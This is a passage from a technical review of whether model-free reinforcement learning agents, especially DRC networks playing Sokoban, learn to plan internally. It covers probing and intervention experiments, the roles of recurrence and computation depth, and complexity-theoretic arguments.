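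VIN's structure suits Sokoban poorly. In Gridworld, only the player moves, so one value per location describes how good every possible situation is. In Sokoban, the value of standing on a square also depends on where the boxes are. A single map of values cannot distinguish between the about 38 million possible arrangements of four identical boxes and a player on an empty 8×8 board. The experimenters also had to change how VIN chose its moves. They told the network where the player was in Gridworld, so that it could read the values there, but in Sokoban it had to learn from the picture where to look. Both differences probably hurt VIN's performance, and its small size may have too, but the experiment cannot separate these effects.

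The Imagination-Augmented Agent (I2A) contains a network that predicts the next image and reward from the current image and an action. For each of the five available actions, I2A simulates taking that action and then following a learned policy, for 15 steps in this experiment. It chooses its move using these simulated sequences and the output of an ordinary network. I2A is not model-free in the sense used here because it trains an explicit model of its environment, although it learns its policy with the same actor-critic algorithm.

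One likely weakness of I2A is that it varies only the first action. After that, it imagines following its policy, so it cannot find a solution that needs an unusual move several steps later unless the policy already makes that move. It also imagines only 15 steps, half the median solution length. However, I2A can do better than the 84% reported here, since its original developers reported 90%. They trained the environment model in advance and generated fresh levels throughout, so the agent could not overfit to a fixed set. Guez and colleagues trained the model together with the policy on a fixed set of levels, and saw some overfitting. Their appendix also gives I2A's test score as 88%, but their main results give 84%.

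ATreeC searches more broadly but less deeply. It compresses the board into a list of numbers, and a learned function predicts how that list would change after each action. The network applies this function to every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, which was two or three in these experiments, then passes the estimated values back up the tree to compare the first moves. With five actions, a tree of depth three contains 125 sequences, but it looks only three moves ahead in a game where a bad push may not matter until much later. The experiments left out the optional training signals that encourage predicted states and rewards to match real ones, so the tree did not have to represent real futures. ATreeC also flattens the image before it plans, which discards the layout of the board.

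Each of these designs builds in one way of planning, and none of the three suits Sokoban well. The DRC instead learns its method during training. Built-in planning is not a handicap in general, however. Chung and colleagues gave an agent, Thinker, a learned model that it could query 19 times before each real move, and let it learn which sequences to try. Thinker solved 88% of levels after 20 million frames and 95% after 50 million, compared with the 80% and 93% that DeepMind had reported for the DRC. Thinker has an advantage in this comparison because it does much more computation per move, but the result suggests that an explicit model can help if the agent chooses how to use it.

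In the same comparison, the other baselines solved at most 45% of levels after 50 million frames, even though one of them, MuZero, has a model and a search program. Chung and colleagues attribute the DRC's large lead to a "well-suited prior for the game". These results are from early in training, and some of the gap would presumably close with more training, as it did for DeepMind's ResNet.

### Why a board-shaped memory helps

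The main part of that prior is the memory's layout. What happens to a Sokoban square depends on the squares around it, and the rules are the same everywhere on the board. A convolutional layer shares both properties because it applies the same small filter at every position. Bush and colleagues probed individual squares because they expected an agent to represent such a game one square at a time.

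The plan extension kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues found can extend a route anywhere on the board once they are learned, whereas a fully connected layer would have to learn the same rule separately for every position. In DeepMind's version of the DRC, each memory block is 10×10×32, or 3,200 numbers. A fully connected map from one block to another needs about 10 million weights, whereas a 3×3 convolution needs about 9,200.

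The one-dimensional LSTM has recurrence and several ticks but no spatial layout. It solved 74% of levels, and Guez and colleagues concluded that recurrence alone was not enough. However, the comparison is confounded. A fully connected layer compresses the encoded image from 3,200 numbers to 200 before it reaches the LSTM's memory, and each LSTM layer has a memory of 200 numbers, one-sixteenth as many as a DRC layer. The LSTM may have done badly because it lost details of the board, had too little memory to hold a plan, or had to learn every rule separately for each location.

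The Atari experiments partly address the first problem. In them, the LSTM received the encoded image uncompressed, so it had 13.7 million parameters, compared with the DRC's 2.9 million. DRC(3,3) still scored much higher on two of the five games and about the same on the other three. A spatial memory can therefore help even when the alternative receives all of the input, but nobody knows how much planning these games require.

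When given extra thinking steps on medium Sokoban levels, the DRC agents solved about 5% more levels, while a one-layer, one-tick version of the LSTM did not improve. This is weak evidence that the LSTM had not learned a computation it could usefully continue, since its memory may have been too small to store the results of any such computation.

### Which parts of the DRC matter?

Guez and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of DRC(3,3) and measured how well each version learned Sokoban. They tried two simpler kinds of memory layer. The first, a gated convolutional network, has no cell state. It computes its new output as

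h = o ⊙ tanh(z),

where z is a convolution of the layer's inputs and its previous output, o is the output gate, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. This version performed almost as well as the ConvLSTM, with half as many parameters in its memory layers. The second version removes the gate as well, leaving h = tanh(z). It was unstable, and its results varied widely between runs. Some form of gating therefore seems necessary for reliable training, but a separate long-term store does not.

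The other parts mattered less. Pool-and-inject, which gives each layer board-wide averages and maximums, made early learning considerably faster. The network reached the same final performance without it, presumably because repeated 3×3 filters can eventually carry the same information across the board. Removing the connection from the top memory layer back to the bottom one made results more variable and final performance slightly worse. Removing the shortcut that carries the encoded image around the memory to the output made little difference, probably because every memory layer already receives it at every tick.

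These results show what the network needs to perform well, but the experimenters did not check whether the altered versions planned. The gated network without a cell state would be especially interesting to examine, because Bush's group decoded plans from the cell state and this network would have to hold any plan in its outputs instead.

### A network that seems to plan without memory

Guez and colleagues expected that deep networks without recurrence could, in principle, carry out an iterative procedure within a single time step. Their ResNet's 96% result could not show whether it had learned such a procedure. Bush and colleagues later trained their own ResNet and examined its internals.

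This network has 24 residual blocks with 32 channels each. Each block applies two convolutions and adds its input to the result. The network never shrinks or pools the image, so every block keeps the board's 8×8 layout. After the last block, the network flattens the activations and passes them through a fully connected layer to produce an action and a value. The experimenters trained it for 250 million transitions, the same as their main DRC agent, and used the same probes for the future directions of the boxes and the agent.

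Bush and colleagues tracked how plans changed from layer to layer in the ResNet, as they had from tick to tick in the DRC. Probes that read a single square became more accurate until about the tenth block for box directions and about the sixteenth for the agent's own steps, then became less accurate. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first works out where to push the boxes and then how the agent should move. The later decline may mean that the last blocks keep only the information needed to choose the next action.

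The researchers also decoded the box routes from each of the first ten blocks at the start of four levels. In one level, the first block's plan sends both boxes on the left to the leftmost target. The upper box can reach only that target, and later blocks redirect the lower box to one further away. In the same level, routes seem to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, as they do in the DRC. By the tenth block, the network had found a working plan in two of the four levels.

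To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited its activations in the levels with a short and a long route. The edits needed probe vectors four times larger than in the main DRC experiments. They worked best at the first block, where they were very successful for both agent and box routes, even though the probes could read the plan more accurately from later blocks. The researchers suggest that the first block makes a rough plan that later blocks refine, so an early edit changes the plan those blocks work on. In later blocks, edits to the agent's route succeeded more often than edits to a box's route, which fits the idea that the network settles the box routes first.

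The edits might also act like a barrier across the short route, as they might in the DRC. This is a greater concern at the first block, which is very close to the input and must still represent the walls, boxes and targets. One could distinguish these explanations by editing the first block and checking whether the plans decoded from later blocks contain the complete long route.

The evidence for planning in this network is suggestive but much weaker than the evidence for the DRC. It comes from one trained network and a few illustrated levels, and Bush and colleagues call it preliminary. They do not report how many levels the network solves, and nobody has traced its circuits as Taufeeque's group did for the DRC.

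### Is recurrence necessary?

If the ResNet result holds up, a network can form and revise a plan without recurrence, provided it has enough layers in sequence to do the work before each move. The ResNet applies 48 convolutions between the observation and the final layers, while a DRC(3,3) applies its memory layers nine times. Each ResNet block also has its own weights, so the network presumably has to learn how to extend a route separately in each block that does it. A recurrent network can learn this once and reuse it at every tick.

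A network without memory also has to plan from scratch at every move, so it cannot finish a plan while walking towards a box. Extra thinking steps before a move don't help either, because the same board always produces the same activations. The thinking-step test would therefore miss planning in a ResNet, even if the ResNet planned well.

Agents seem to perform worse when they don't carry their state from one move to the next. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared convolutional Sokoban agents with and without this memory that were otherwise similar. Unlike the 2019 comparison, it gave both kinds about the same amount of computation per move. The agents with memory earned higher returns at all three computation budgets tested. At the largest budget, agents without memory kept improving with depth through 16 layers, so extra layers partly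 made up for the lack of memory.

The researchers acknowledge that ConvLSTM layers may favour the version with memory, since they are designed to store information. They therefore repeated the test with simpler convolutional layers, where the two versions differed only in one connection that carried the previous move's final activations into the first layer. Agents with this connection again needed fewer layers to reach their best performance. The next section discusses how best to divide computation between layers and repeated passes.

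Anokhin and colleagues used plan probes only on the agents with memory, so their experiment doesn't show whether those without memory planned less, planned worse, or relied on heuristics. On present evidence, recurrence makes it easier to perform well and lets an agent keep a plan between moves, but it is probably not necessary for planning. By contrast, every Sokoban network in which researchers have found signs of a plan was convolutional and had activations laid out like the board.

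### Transformers and other untested networks

This pattern may partly reflect where researchers have looked. A board-shaped network is convenient to study because researchers can guess that it stores information about each square at the corresponding position. Bush and colleagues note that this assumption probably fails for some agents, such as those made only of fully connected layers. Researchers would then have to probe a whole layer at once and might need non-linear probes, which would make it harder to tell whether the network or the probe computed the plan. The one-dimensional LSTM could have contained a plan that nobody tried to decode.

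Transformers are the most important gap in the evidence. Their attention mechanism lets each part of the input draw information directly from any other part, so they do not have the DRC's bias towards nearby squares. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used both probes and interventions to test for planning in a transformer agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning. The large chess networks discussed later include transformers, but they learned with the help of search programs.

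The closest test is *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), which trains very small transformers to find paths through graphs. It uses imitation and two model-free methods, policy gradients and Q-learning. During reinforcement learning, a one-layer transformer's attention shifted increasingly to the target node, which received over 95% of it after Q-learning. The behavior of a two-layer version also depended only on the current node and the target.

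This looks more like a learned heuristic than planning, since the network seems to map the current node and the target directly to the next step. However, attention weights show only which inputs a network uses. If the graph never changes, a planner would also need only the current node and the target as inputs, because it could store the connections in its weights. One or two layers also leave little room to follow a path step by step, so the result is weak evidence about what a deeper transformer would learn.

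Bush and colleagues draw a parallel between the DRC's revised plans and DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned through reinforcement learning to correct itself while reasoning. However, DeepSeek-R1 makes these corrections in the text it writes, which it then reads back as input. This lets a transformer compute over many steps without recurrence inside the network, but it is not evidence that the model forms and revises plans in its activations before it writes anything.

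## How much do recurrence and repeated computation matter?

The ResNet result suggests that planning doesn't require recurrence, but recurrence may be an efficient way to provide what planning needs. It adds serial depth (more layers applied in sequence before each action) without adding parameters, because every repetition uses the same weights. It also lets a network carry memory from one environment step to the next. Comparisons between networks often change serial depth, weight sharing, parameter count and memory together, but a few experiments partly separate their effects.

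### Three ways to arrange nine layer applications

DRC(1,9), DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) each apply memory layers nine times per environment step, so comparing them varies how many of those applications share weights while keeping serial depth roughly constant.

| | DRC(1,9) | DRC(3,3) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory layers | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Ticks per environment step | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Parameters in DeepMind's version | 1.75 million | 2.04 million | about 2.9 million |
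| Numbers in memory per square | 64 | 192 | 576 |

The parameter count for DRC(9,1) is an estimate that assumes each extra layer adds as many parameters as it does in DRC(3,3). The last row counts the cell states and outputs of all layers. Extra layers let a network learn more rules, but they also give it more room to store a plan, which complicates the comparison. In the DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque's group reverse-engineered, 59 channels marked future paths, whereas a DRC(1,9) has only 32 output channels in total.

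Guez and colleagues found that repetition without stacking was less effective on the unfiltered levels. Stacking without repetition led to slower learning at first but about the same final performance as DRC(3,3). When trained on the medium levels, DRC(9,1) again started more slowly than DRC(3,3), but after a billion steps it solved 94% of the test levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

Weight sharing would explain the difference in early learning. When a DRC(3,3) learns to extend a route by one square, it can use that rule at all three ticks. A DRC(9,1) has to learn the rule separately in each layer that applies it, or wait until the next environment step to apply it again. With enough training, the DRC(9,1)'s extra parameters and memory apparently outweigh this disadvantage. The poor result for DRC(1,9) suggests that a single layer is too small to do everything the game requires, however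 often it runs.

Bush and colleagues later trained their own DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) for 100 million transitions each and looked for plans inside them. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. Their main DRC(3,3) agent solved 97.3%, but it trained for 250 million transitions, so its score isn't directly comparable.

Both new agents held plans. In DRC(1,9), probes that read a single square predicted the future directions of the agent and the boxes much better than the baseline. Edits with the probe vectors redirected the agent's route very reliably. They redirected boxes less often, but much more often than random vectors did.

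In DRC(9,1), the probes detected robust plans only near the top of the stack, with box directions in layers six to eight and the agent's directions in layers eight and nine. Edits to box routes worked better in layer six than in layer eight, although the probes decoded the plan more accurately from layer eight. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the box plan but only layer six changes it, and that later layers compute how the agent should carry it out. As in the ResNet, the edits needed probe vectors four times larger than those in the main experiments.

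These results come from one trained network of each kind, but they show that planning does not depend on the three-by-three arrangement. DRC(9,1) makes only one pass per environment step, like an ordinary recurrent network, so planning does not require several ticks per step, at least when the stack is deep.

### How far can a route grow in one step?

The arrangement might still affect how quickly a plan forms, because a 3×3 filter reads only a square and its immediate neighbours. Each layer application can therefore move information by at most one square. Suppose a network has to fill in a route of 15 squares, which is long for Sokoban's 8×8 playing area, where pushing a box from corner to corner without obstacles takes 14 pushes.

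Drawing the route from one end would take 15 layer applications in sequence. A DRC(3,3) makes nine per environment step, so it would finish during the second step. Trained DRC agents draw from both ends at once, so the two parts can meet after eight applications, within the first step.

This calculation assumes that each layer passes the route to the next layer, which extends it by another square. If each layer instead extends only its own copy of the route, once per tick, a DRC(3,3) can add only three squares to each end per environment step. The table gives the minimum number of environment steps under both assumptions.

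| Agent | Layers extend one another's routes: one end / both ends | Each layer extends only its own: one end / both ends |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| DRC(3,3) | 2 / 1 | 5 / 3 |
| DRC(9,1) | 2 / 1 | 15 / 8 |
| DRC(1,1) | 15 / 8 | 15 / 8 |

The plan extension kernels in the reverse-engineered DRC(3,3) support the basic picture. In the idealised formula given earlier, a kernel copies a marking to the next square in either direction, so a route grows by one square per application. The formula also feeds a channel back into itself, which corresponds to the slower assumption. Other connections between layers can help extend a route, so the true speed of DRC(3,3) probably lies between the two columns. Bush and colleagues observed that DRC(9,1) took more environment steps to form a plan than DRC(1,9) or DRC(3,3). This fits the slower assumption better, since all three would take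 equally long under the faster one.

The calculation leaves out several shortcuts. The encoder gathers information from nearby squares before the memory layers start. In DeepMind's agent, the encoder's two convolutions together cover an area 20 pixels wide, or two and a half squares. In the agent trained by Taufeeque and colleagues, where each square is a single pixel, two 4×4 convolutions cover seven squares across. The board-wide averages and maximums also carry information to every square within a tick. They can indicate that an empty target exists somewhere, but they don't preserve the layout of a route. The fully connected layers at the end read the whole board at once, so a plan can affect the next move without first spreading to the agent's square.

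Other simplifications make the estimate too optimistic. A route that runs into a wall must be erased, and the negative values that erase it also spread one square at a time. If the network follows a wrong branch for six squares and then erases it back to the junction, it uses about 12 applications before starting on the right branch. Markings also weaken as they spread, which is why the network modified by Taufeeque's group could solve the longer zigzag levels with stronger kernels but not with more thinking time. Drawing a long route requires both enough serial depth and a learned rule that can be repeated many times without losing the signal.

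### What does an agent gain from more time?

Guez and colleagues measured a gain of about 5% on medium levels when they made DRC agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start. The agents had trained only on unfiltered levels. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 levels.

Later groups reproduced the gain in agents they trained themselves. Bush and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved more medium and hard levels when given up to five thinking steps. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps, perhaps because such a long pause puts the memory into unfamiliar states.

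Taufeeque and colleagues also examined levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none. Without the thinking steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps earlier. It seems to have taken an early reward in a way that made the rest of the level impossible. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues are moderately confident that thinking steps help because they let the plan grow long enough to reveal the problem before the agent makes an irreversible push.

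Under this explanation, a better planner need not gain more from a pause. Five thinking steps gave Bush's DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) the same 45 extra layer applications, but DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8% more medium levels while DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more. DRC(1,9) can apply its route-drawing rule nine times before its first move, so it may have less planning left to do. Its remaining failures could also come from its small size, which more time would not change. DRC(9,1) builds plans over more environment steps, so it has more to gain from standing still.

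The plans decoded from DRC(1,9) became more accurate over its 45 extra ticks, but a plan can match the agent's later moves without solving the level. The 0.8% gain is also so small that results from a single trained network are weak evidence of any benefit.

Thinking time therefore measures how much useful computation an agent leaves unfinished when it makes its first move. That amount can change during training even if the agent continues to plan, as a later section describes. It also depends on the agent's normal behavior, since some DRC agents delay their first push without being forced to.

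Even with more time, a DRC may fail to solve levels that an explicit search can solve. Guez and colleagues tested their DRC(9,1) on the hard levels, and it solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. They then used a DRC(1,1) to guide Levin Tree Search, a handwritten algorithm that explores possible sequences of moves. This solved 94% but took ten hours, more than 12 times as long. The search used a much smaller network, so its advantage must come from exploring far more possibilities than the DRC(9,1) could evaluate internally.

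### Can memory between moves replace depth within a move?

A DRC(1,1) applies its single memory layer only once per environment step, which on its own would give very little serial depth for planning. Taufeeque and colleagues still report that a DRC(1,1) they trained gave results similar to those of their DRC(3,3), whose plan affects its actions and improves with more computation. They also found a causally represented plan in a ResNet, which adds to the preliminary evidence from Bush's group.

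The DRC(1,1)'s memory persists between environment steps, so it can extend a route by one square, make a move, and then extend the route again. DeepMind and Bush et al. both trained their agents on sequences of 20 environment steps, adjusting the weights to account for how the memory at one step affected later steps. Reward could therefore reinforce a calculation that influenced a move several steps later.

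The network DeepMind used to select the medium levels was also a DRC(1,1), but it kept no memory between steps. Probing it for plans would directly test what memory contributes. It applies a 3×3 filter only once after the encoder, so it would have very little chance to trace a route, though it could have learned good local rules.

Memory and depth thus seem to be partly interchangeable. The agents trained by Anokhin's group fit this pattern, since those that carried memory between moves needed fewer layers. But spreading computation over several moves is a poor substitute for depth when the first push can make the level unsolvable. By the earlier calculation, which ignores any help from the encoder, a DRC(1,1) needs at least eight environment steps to connect the two ends of a 15-square route. If the nearest box is two steps away, the agent has to delay, rely on a heuristic, or push before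 its plan is complete.

### More computation with the same number of parameters

The DRC comparisons never isolate repeated computation completely. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, come closer by training policies with the same parameters but different numbers of internal steps. Their network has no spatial layout. It encodes the observation as a list of numbers x, starts from an empty state c₀ = 0, and repeatedly applies

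cᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ ⊙ cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) ⊙ Iᵢ.

Here fᵢ is a gate, Iᵢ is the proposed new content, and ⊙ is again element-by-element multiplication. The network computes both fᵢ and Iᵢ from x and the current state, using the same weights at every repetition. A skip connection also adds the previous state to each result. The state starts at zero for each decision, so any benefit must come from computation within that decision, not from memory carried between moves.

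Ghugare and colleagues tested this design on 31 tasks. Some were grid puzzles in which an agent picks up boxes and places them on targets. Others were versions of Lights Out, where pressing a switch also changes its neighbours. The rest were simulated robot tasks that agents had to learn from recorded data. On the hardest box puzzles and robot manipulation tasks, performance increased by up to ten times when the policy used ten internal steps instead of one. In the grid puzzles and Lights Out, performance often peaked at five steps. Performance improved only slightly on navigation tasks that mainly required joining familiar paths.

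They also compared the ten-step policy with a ResNet of the same effective depth, whose layers did not share weights. In one 4×5 version of Lights Out, the ten-step policy solved 72.3% of training tasks and the ResNet 0.3%. The difference was smaller elsewhere. In one box puzzle, both solved about 99% by the end, but after a tenth of the training the ten-step policy had reached 88.0% and the ResNet 45.7%. The ResNet had about five times as many parameters, so parameter count cannot explain the advantage. This agrees with the slower start of DRC(9,1) and suggests that weight sharing makes an iterative rule easier to learn.

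Sharing weights was not enough, however. When Ghugare and colleagues repeated an ordinary residual block with no gates, it gained much less from additional steps. Guez and colleagues had found that a DRC without gates trained unreliably. Gates may help because they let each repetition keep most of what the network has already computed and change only part of it.

Extra computation could also have improved performance indirectly, by helping the agent explore and collect better training data. To test this, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second, passive agent on the experience of an active one. A passive agent with five internal steps learned far more than the active one-step agent did from the same data. A passive one-step agent trained on data from a five-step agent did worse than an ordinary one-step agent. The main benefit of extra computation therefore seems to be that it lets the agent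 express a better policy. The one-step agent's poor result is harder to interpret because learning from another agent's actions is difficult in itself.

The benefit was greatest early in an episode. Ghugare and colleagues measured how much return a five-step policy would lose by using a one-step policy for n moves and then switching back:

loss = v₅(s₀) − (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv₅(sₙ)),

where v₅ is the value of following the five-step policy and sₙ is the state after the n moves. In one box puzzle, this loss peaked in the first half of the episode and approached zero near the end, when most boxes were in place. Thinking time in Sokoban also helps most at the beginning, when a mistaken push can make the later moves useless.

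Ghugare and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why some problems require more computation. They represent a policy as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and limit how many steps it can take on an input of length n. They compare policies with a time limit of g(n) to policies with a limit proportional to t(n), where g(n) grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). They prove that in some environment, an optimal policy fits within the larger limit but every policy within the smaller limit performs arbitrarily worse. The proof also assumes a fixed maximum program length, so that a policy can't get around the time limit by storing ever more answers.

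A second theorem shows that, in some environments, a policy with too little time can match the optimal policy on every training task but fail on infinitely many longer ones. This formalises the difference between a heuristic that covers the training cases and an algorithm that works beyond them. In the experiments, the repeated network generalised better to longer tasks than the ResNet on most of the problems. But the theorems prove only that such environments exist, not that Sokoban is one of them or that training will find the better algorithm when the network has enough time to run it.

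Ghugare and colleagues also did not test for planning. They measured success and generalisation, but did not probe the network for future actions or try to edit a plan. In Lights Out, for example, the network could use repeated computation to solve the puzzle's underlying equations without considering any sequence of presses. The study is good evidence that repeated computation with shared weights helps model-free agents, but only indirect evidence that it helps them learn to plan.

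### Letting the agent choose how long to compute

If difficult decisions need more computation than easy ones, a fixed number of ticks is wasteful. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained policies to choose their own depth before each action, a method they call Adaptive Internal Computation. After each internal step, the network gives an action distribution and a probability of stopping. If h_d is the probability of stopping on reaching depth d, the overall probability of acting at that depth is

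q(d) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_{d−1})h_d,

except that the network must stop at a maximum depth of eight. Training treats the depth and the action as one choice. A good result makes both more likely, while a penalty on expected depth discourages unnecessary steps. The network encodes each observation afresh and refines it with the same weights at every depth.

Salla and Stepputtis also prove that flexible depth can help in a simplified case. Suppose a fraction ε of decisions need K steps and the rest need one. An ideal policy then uses 1 + ε(K − 1) steps on average, which is 1.7 if one decision in ten needs eight steps. A policy with the same average, but whose number of steps doesn't depend on the state, must stop too early on some of the difficult decisions. Sokoban seems to have this structure, since a few pushes determine whether the rest of the level can be solved. However, the proof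 assumes that the ideal policy can already identify the difficult decisions.

The trained policies used 3.3 steps on average across 12 tasks, including robot control, navigation and a language task. They achieved a higher mean reward than the best fixed-depth policy on seven tasks, tied on one and did worse on four, but only three of the seven improvements were statistically significant. More computation did not always help. On a task with rare events, a policy fixed at one step scored 0.634, while the adaptive policy scored 0.592.

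The experiments also do not clearly separate the benefit of choosing when to do extra computation from the benefit of the extra computation itself. On a task where a robot picked up a cube, adding adaptive stopping to a one-step policy raised the reward from 0.421 to 0.472. But the adaptive policy used 3.6 steps on average, and a separately trained policy that could use up to four steps reached 0.491. The clearest advantage of adaptive stopping in this study is similar performance with less computation.

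Salla and Stepputtis then tested whether the trained policies relied on their extra computation steps. They forced each policy to act after one step on the decisions where it had used the most steps. Across the nine tasks where the method had outperformed a fixed policy with the same eight-step limit, this reduced reward by 0.089 on average, compared with 0.043 for the same number of randomly chosen decisions. Most of the difference arose because the targeted decisions lost more steps. When the researchers matched the total number of steps removed, the difference fell to 0.012.

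This intervention tests whether computation affects behaviour, not whether the computation contains a plan. The later steps might compare future actions, or they might improve the policy's estimate of an object's position or refine a single movement. Distinguishing these possibilities would require decoding future actions after each internal step and checking whether changing their representation altered what the agent did next, as Bush's group did with the DRC.

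## What must the environment demand before planning is worth learning?

A network with enough serial depth can plan, but training may not lead it to do so if a learned heuristic earns nearly as much reward. Guez and colleagues chose environments where they expected heuristics to fall short because there are too many situations to memorise, some mistakes are permanent, and the rules are much simpler than the best policy. Sokoban is a good environment in which to look for planning because it has all three properties, but their overlap makes it hard to tell which one matters.

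Variety matters because an agent that rarely meets the same position twice can't rely on remembering what worked. Each of Sokoban's 64 playing squares can be wall or floor, which allows up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) wall layouts, even before counting box positions. However, variety doesn't rule out heuristics, because a simple rule can cover any number of positions.

When mistakes are permanent, even a small error rate can make an agent fail often. Suppose a heuristic is right 95% of the time, and a level contains ten choices that the agent can't reverse. If the errors are independent, an agent following the heuristic solves only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of such levels. If the agent could undo a bad push, the same errors would mostly just add a few extra steps. It would also have less need to plan, because it could test moves on the board instead.

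A network has limited capacity, so if a few rules produce a very complicated best policy, it may be easier to store the rules and work out their consequences than to store the policy.

### A simple environment with a complicated policy

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment in which this difference is exponential. The state is a number s between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions:

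f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1, and f(s, 1) = (2s + 2⁻ᴴ) mod 1,

where "mod 1" means discarding the whole part. H equals 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead matter under the discount factor γ. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever s is at least one half, and pays a small charge for using action 1.

In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and the reward depends on the first digit after the point. Take H = 4 and s = 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. The extra 1 becomes the first digit three moves later and earns a reward, so action 1 is better. For s = 0.10111, the fifth digit is already 1, so action 0 is better. These two states are 1/32 apart, and the best action changes at every interval of that size. The best policy therefore has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and over two million for H = 20, while the rule for each action never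 has more than three pieces.

Dong and colleagues prove that even to earn 92% of the best possible reward, a piecewise linear policy needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers would need exponentially many units to produce them. In their experiments, standard model-free algorithms failed to reach the best reward even with plenty of data, whereas planning with a model solved the problem efficiently. They also found complicated value functions in a fair share of randomly generated environments with simple rules, so the effect isn't limited to one contrived case.

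Deep networks can avoid this problem because the number of pieces a network can produce grows exponentially with its number of layers. A network with about H layers could in principle double s once per layer until the relevant digit reached the front. This model-free policy would then be applying part of the environment's rules internally.

The difficulty also depends on how the agent receives the state. If it received the binary digits separately, it would only need to read digit H + 1 and choose action 1 when that digit is 0, a heuristic that doesn't evaluate consequences. A policy can therefore be hard for a particular network to represent even when the problem doesn't require planning.

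An environment's rules are also not always simpler than a good policy. Dong and colleagues point out that parts of an environment can behave in very complicated ways without affecting reward, and an agent is better off ignoring those parts. A large state space does not by itself make planning worth learning either. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) describes networks that approximate value functions in high-dimensional environments without needing exponentially more resources as dimensions are added.

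### How much depth does a puzzle require?

In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) worked backwards from the goal to calculate how large a network would be sufficient for puzzles made of separate objects. In Blocks World, a classic planning problem, a robot hand moves stacked blocks one at a time. To clear block B, the hand must remove the block on top of it, but first it must clear that block too, and so on up the stack. If a network takes one of these backward steps per layer, the depth it needs grows with the height of the stack.

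Mao and colleagues measure a network's size by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of layers, and breadth is the number of objects the network must relate at once. Breadth grows when solving a puzzle requires preserving many earlier achievements while working on the next one. Some puzzles need only a fixed depth and breadth, however many objects they contain. Blocks World needs a fixed breadth but more depth as objects are added, and Sokoban needs more of both. Mao and colleagues connect this kind of difficulty with limited resources, such as the free space that boxes must share in a small warehouse.

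They then trained small networks by policy gradients, a model-free method, and found that depth mattered as predicted. One task was to move goods by truck between cities. After training on small maps, a three-layer network solved every test with 10 cities, 30% of those with 30, and 23% of those with 50. A network that used more layers on larger maps solved them all. In Blocks World, a shallow network could always clear the target block eventually by dropping other blocks onto the table at random. With 50 blocks, it took 15.7 moves on average, compared with 3.5 for the deeper network. Blocks World therefore requires a deeper network only if solutions must be short.

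A task can require a deep network without requiring search. In Blocks World, the next subgoal is always obvious, so a network can work through the subgoals in order without comparing alternatives. According to Mao and colleagues, Sokoban has no comparably simple rule for picking the next subgoal. The player has to decide which box to move, in what order and by which route, and a decision about one box can limit the options for another. An agent in this position would benefit from considering more than one route. The theory doesn't prove that it must, though, because the results are mostly upper bounds, which show that a network of a certain size is large enough but not that every smaller network would fail.

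### What PSPACE-completeness means for a small board

Culberson proved that Sokoban on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete. Unless P = PSPACE, which most complexity theorists doubt, no program can solve every board in time that grows only polynomially with board size. Mao and colleagues infer that a network of fixed size probably can't solve Sokoban in general.

The proof does not establish how hard the game is at any particular board size. Bush and colleagues cite it as a reason the game is difficult, but their boards are all 8×8. An ordinary computer can search all of the roughly 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player on such a board. Even a 10×10 board with all 100 squares open would have only about 376 million.

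A fixed board size also limits the depth and breadth a network could need. In Mao and colleagues' analysis, a network of fixed depth and breadth is enough whenever solutions have a maximum length, and Boxoban episodes have a step limit. In principle, an agent could also use a table of the best move for every position in every possible level, though the table would be far too large to build, and the network might be too. Complexity theory therefore can't establish that an agent has to plan on an 8×8 board. The proof is also about the hardest boards of each size, and randomly generated levels may be much easier. The practical obstacle to memorising is the number of different levels.

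### Training on fewer levels

The number of training levels is one of the few demands that researchers have varied directly. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 of the unfiltered levels, repeating the smaller sets many times. They tested every agent on the same unseen levels. DRC(3,3) does about three times as much computation as DRC(1,1) and has slightly more parameters.

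With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on the test set than on the training set, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. The larger network, DRC(3,3), generalised better with all three training sets, even though it had more room to memorise levels. Both networks had at least 175 parameters for each of the 10,000 levels, so neither was obviously short of room to memorise them. The larger network's additional computation may have made a general method easier to learn, while the smaller network may have had to rely more on features of the particular levels it had seen.

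The same difference appeared when Guez and colleagues trained both networks to imitate an expert's moves instead of learning from reward. The two networks' errors on small training sets were similar, but DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels. Its advantage therefore can't come only from finding more rewards during training.

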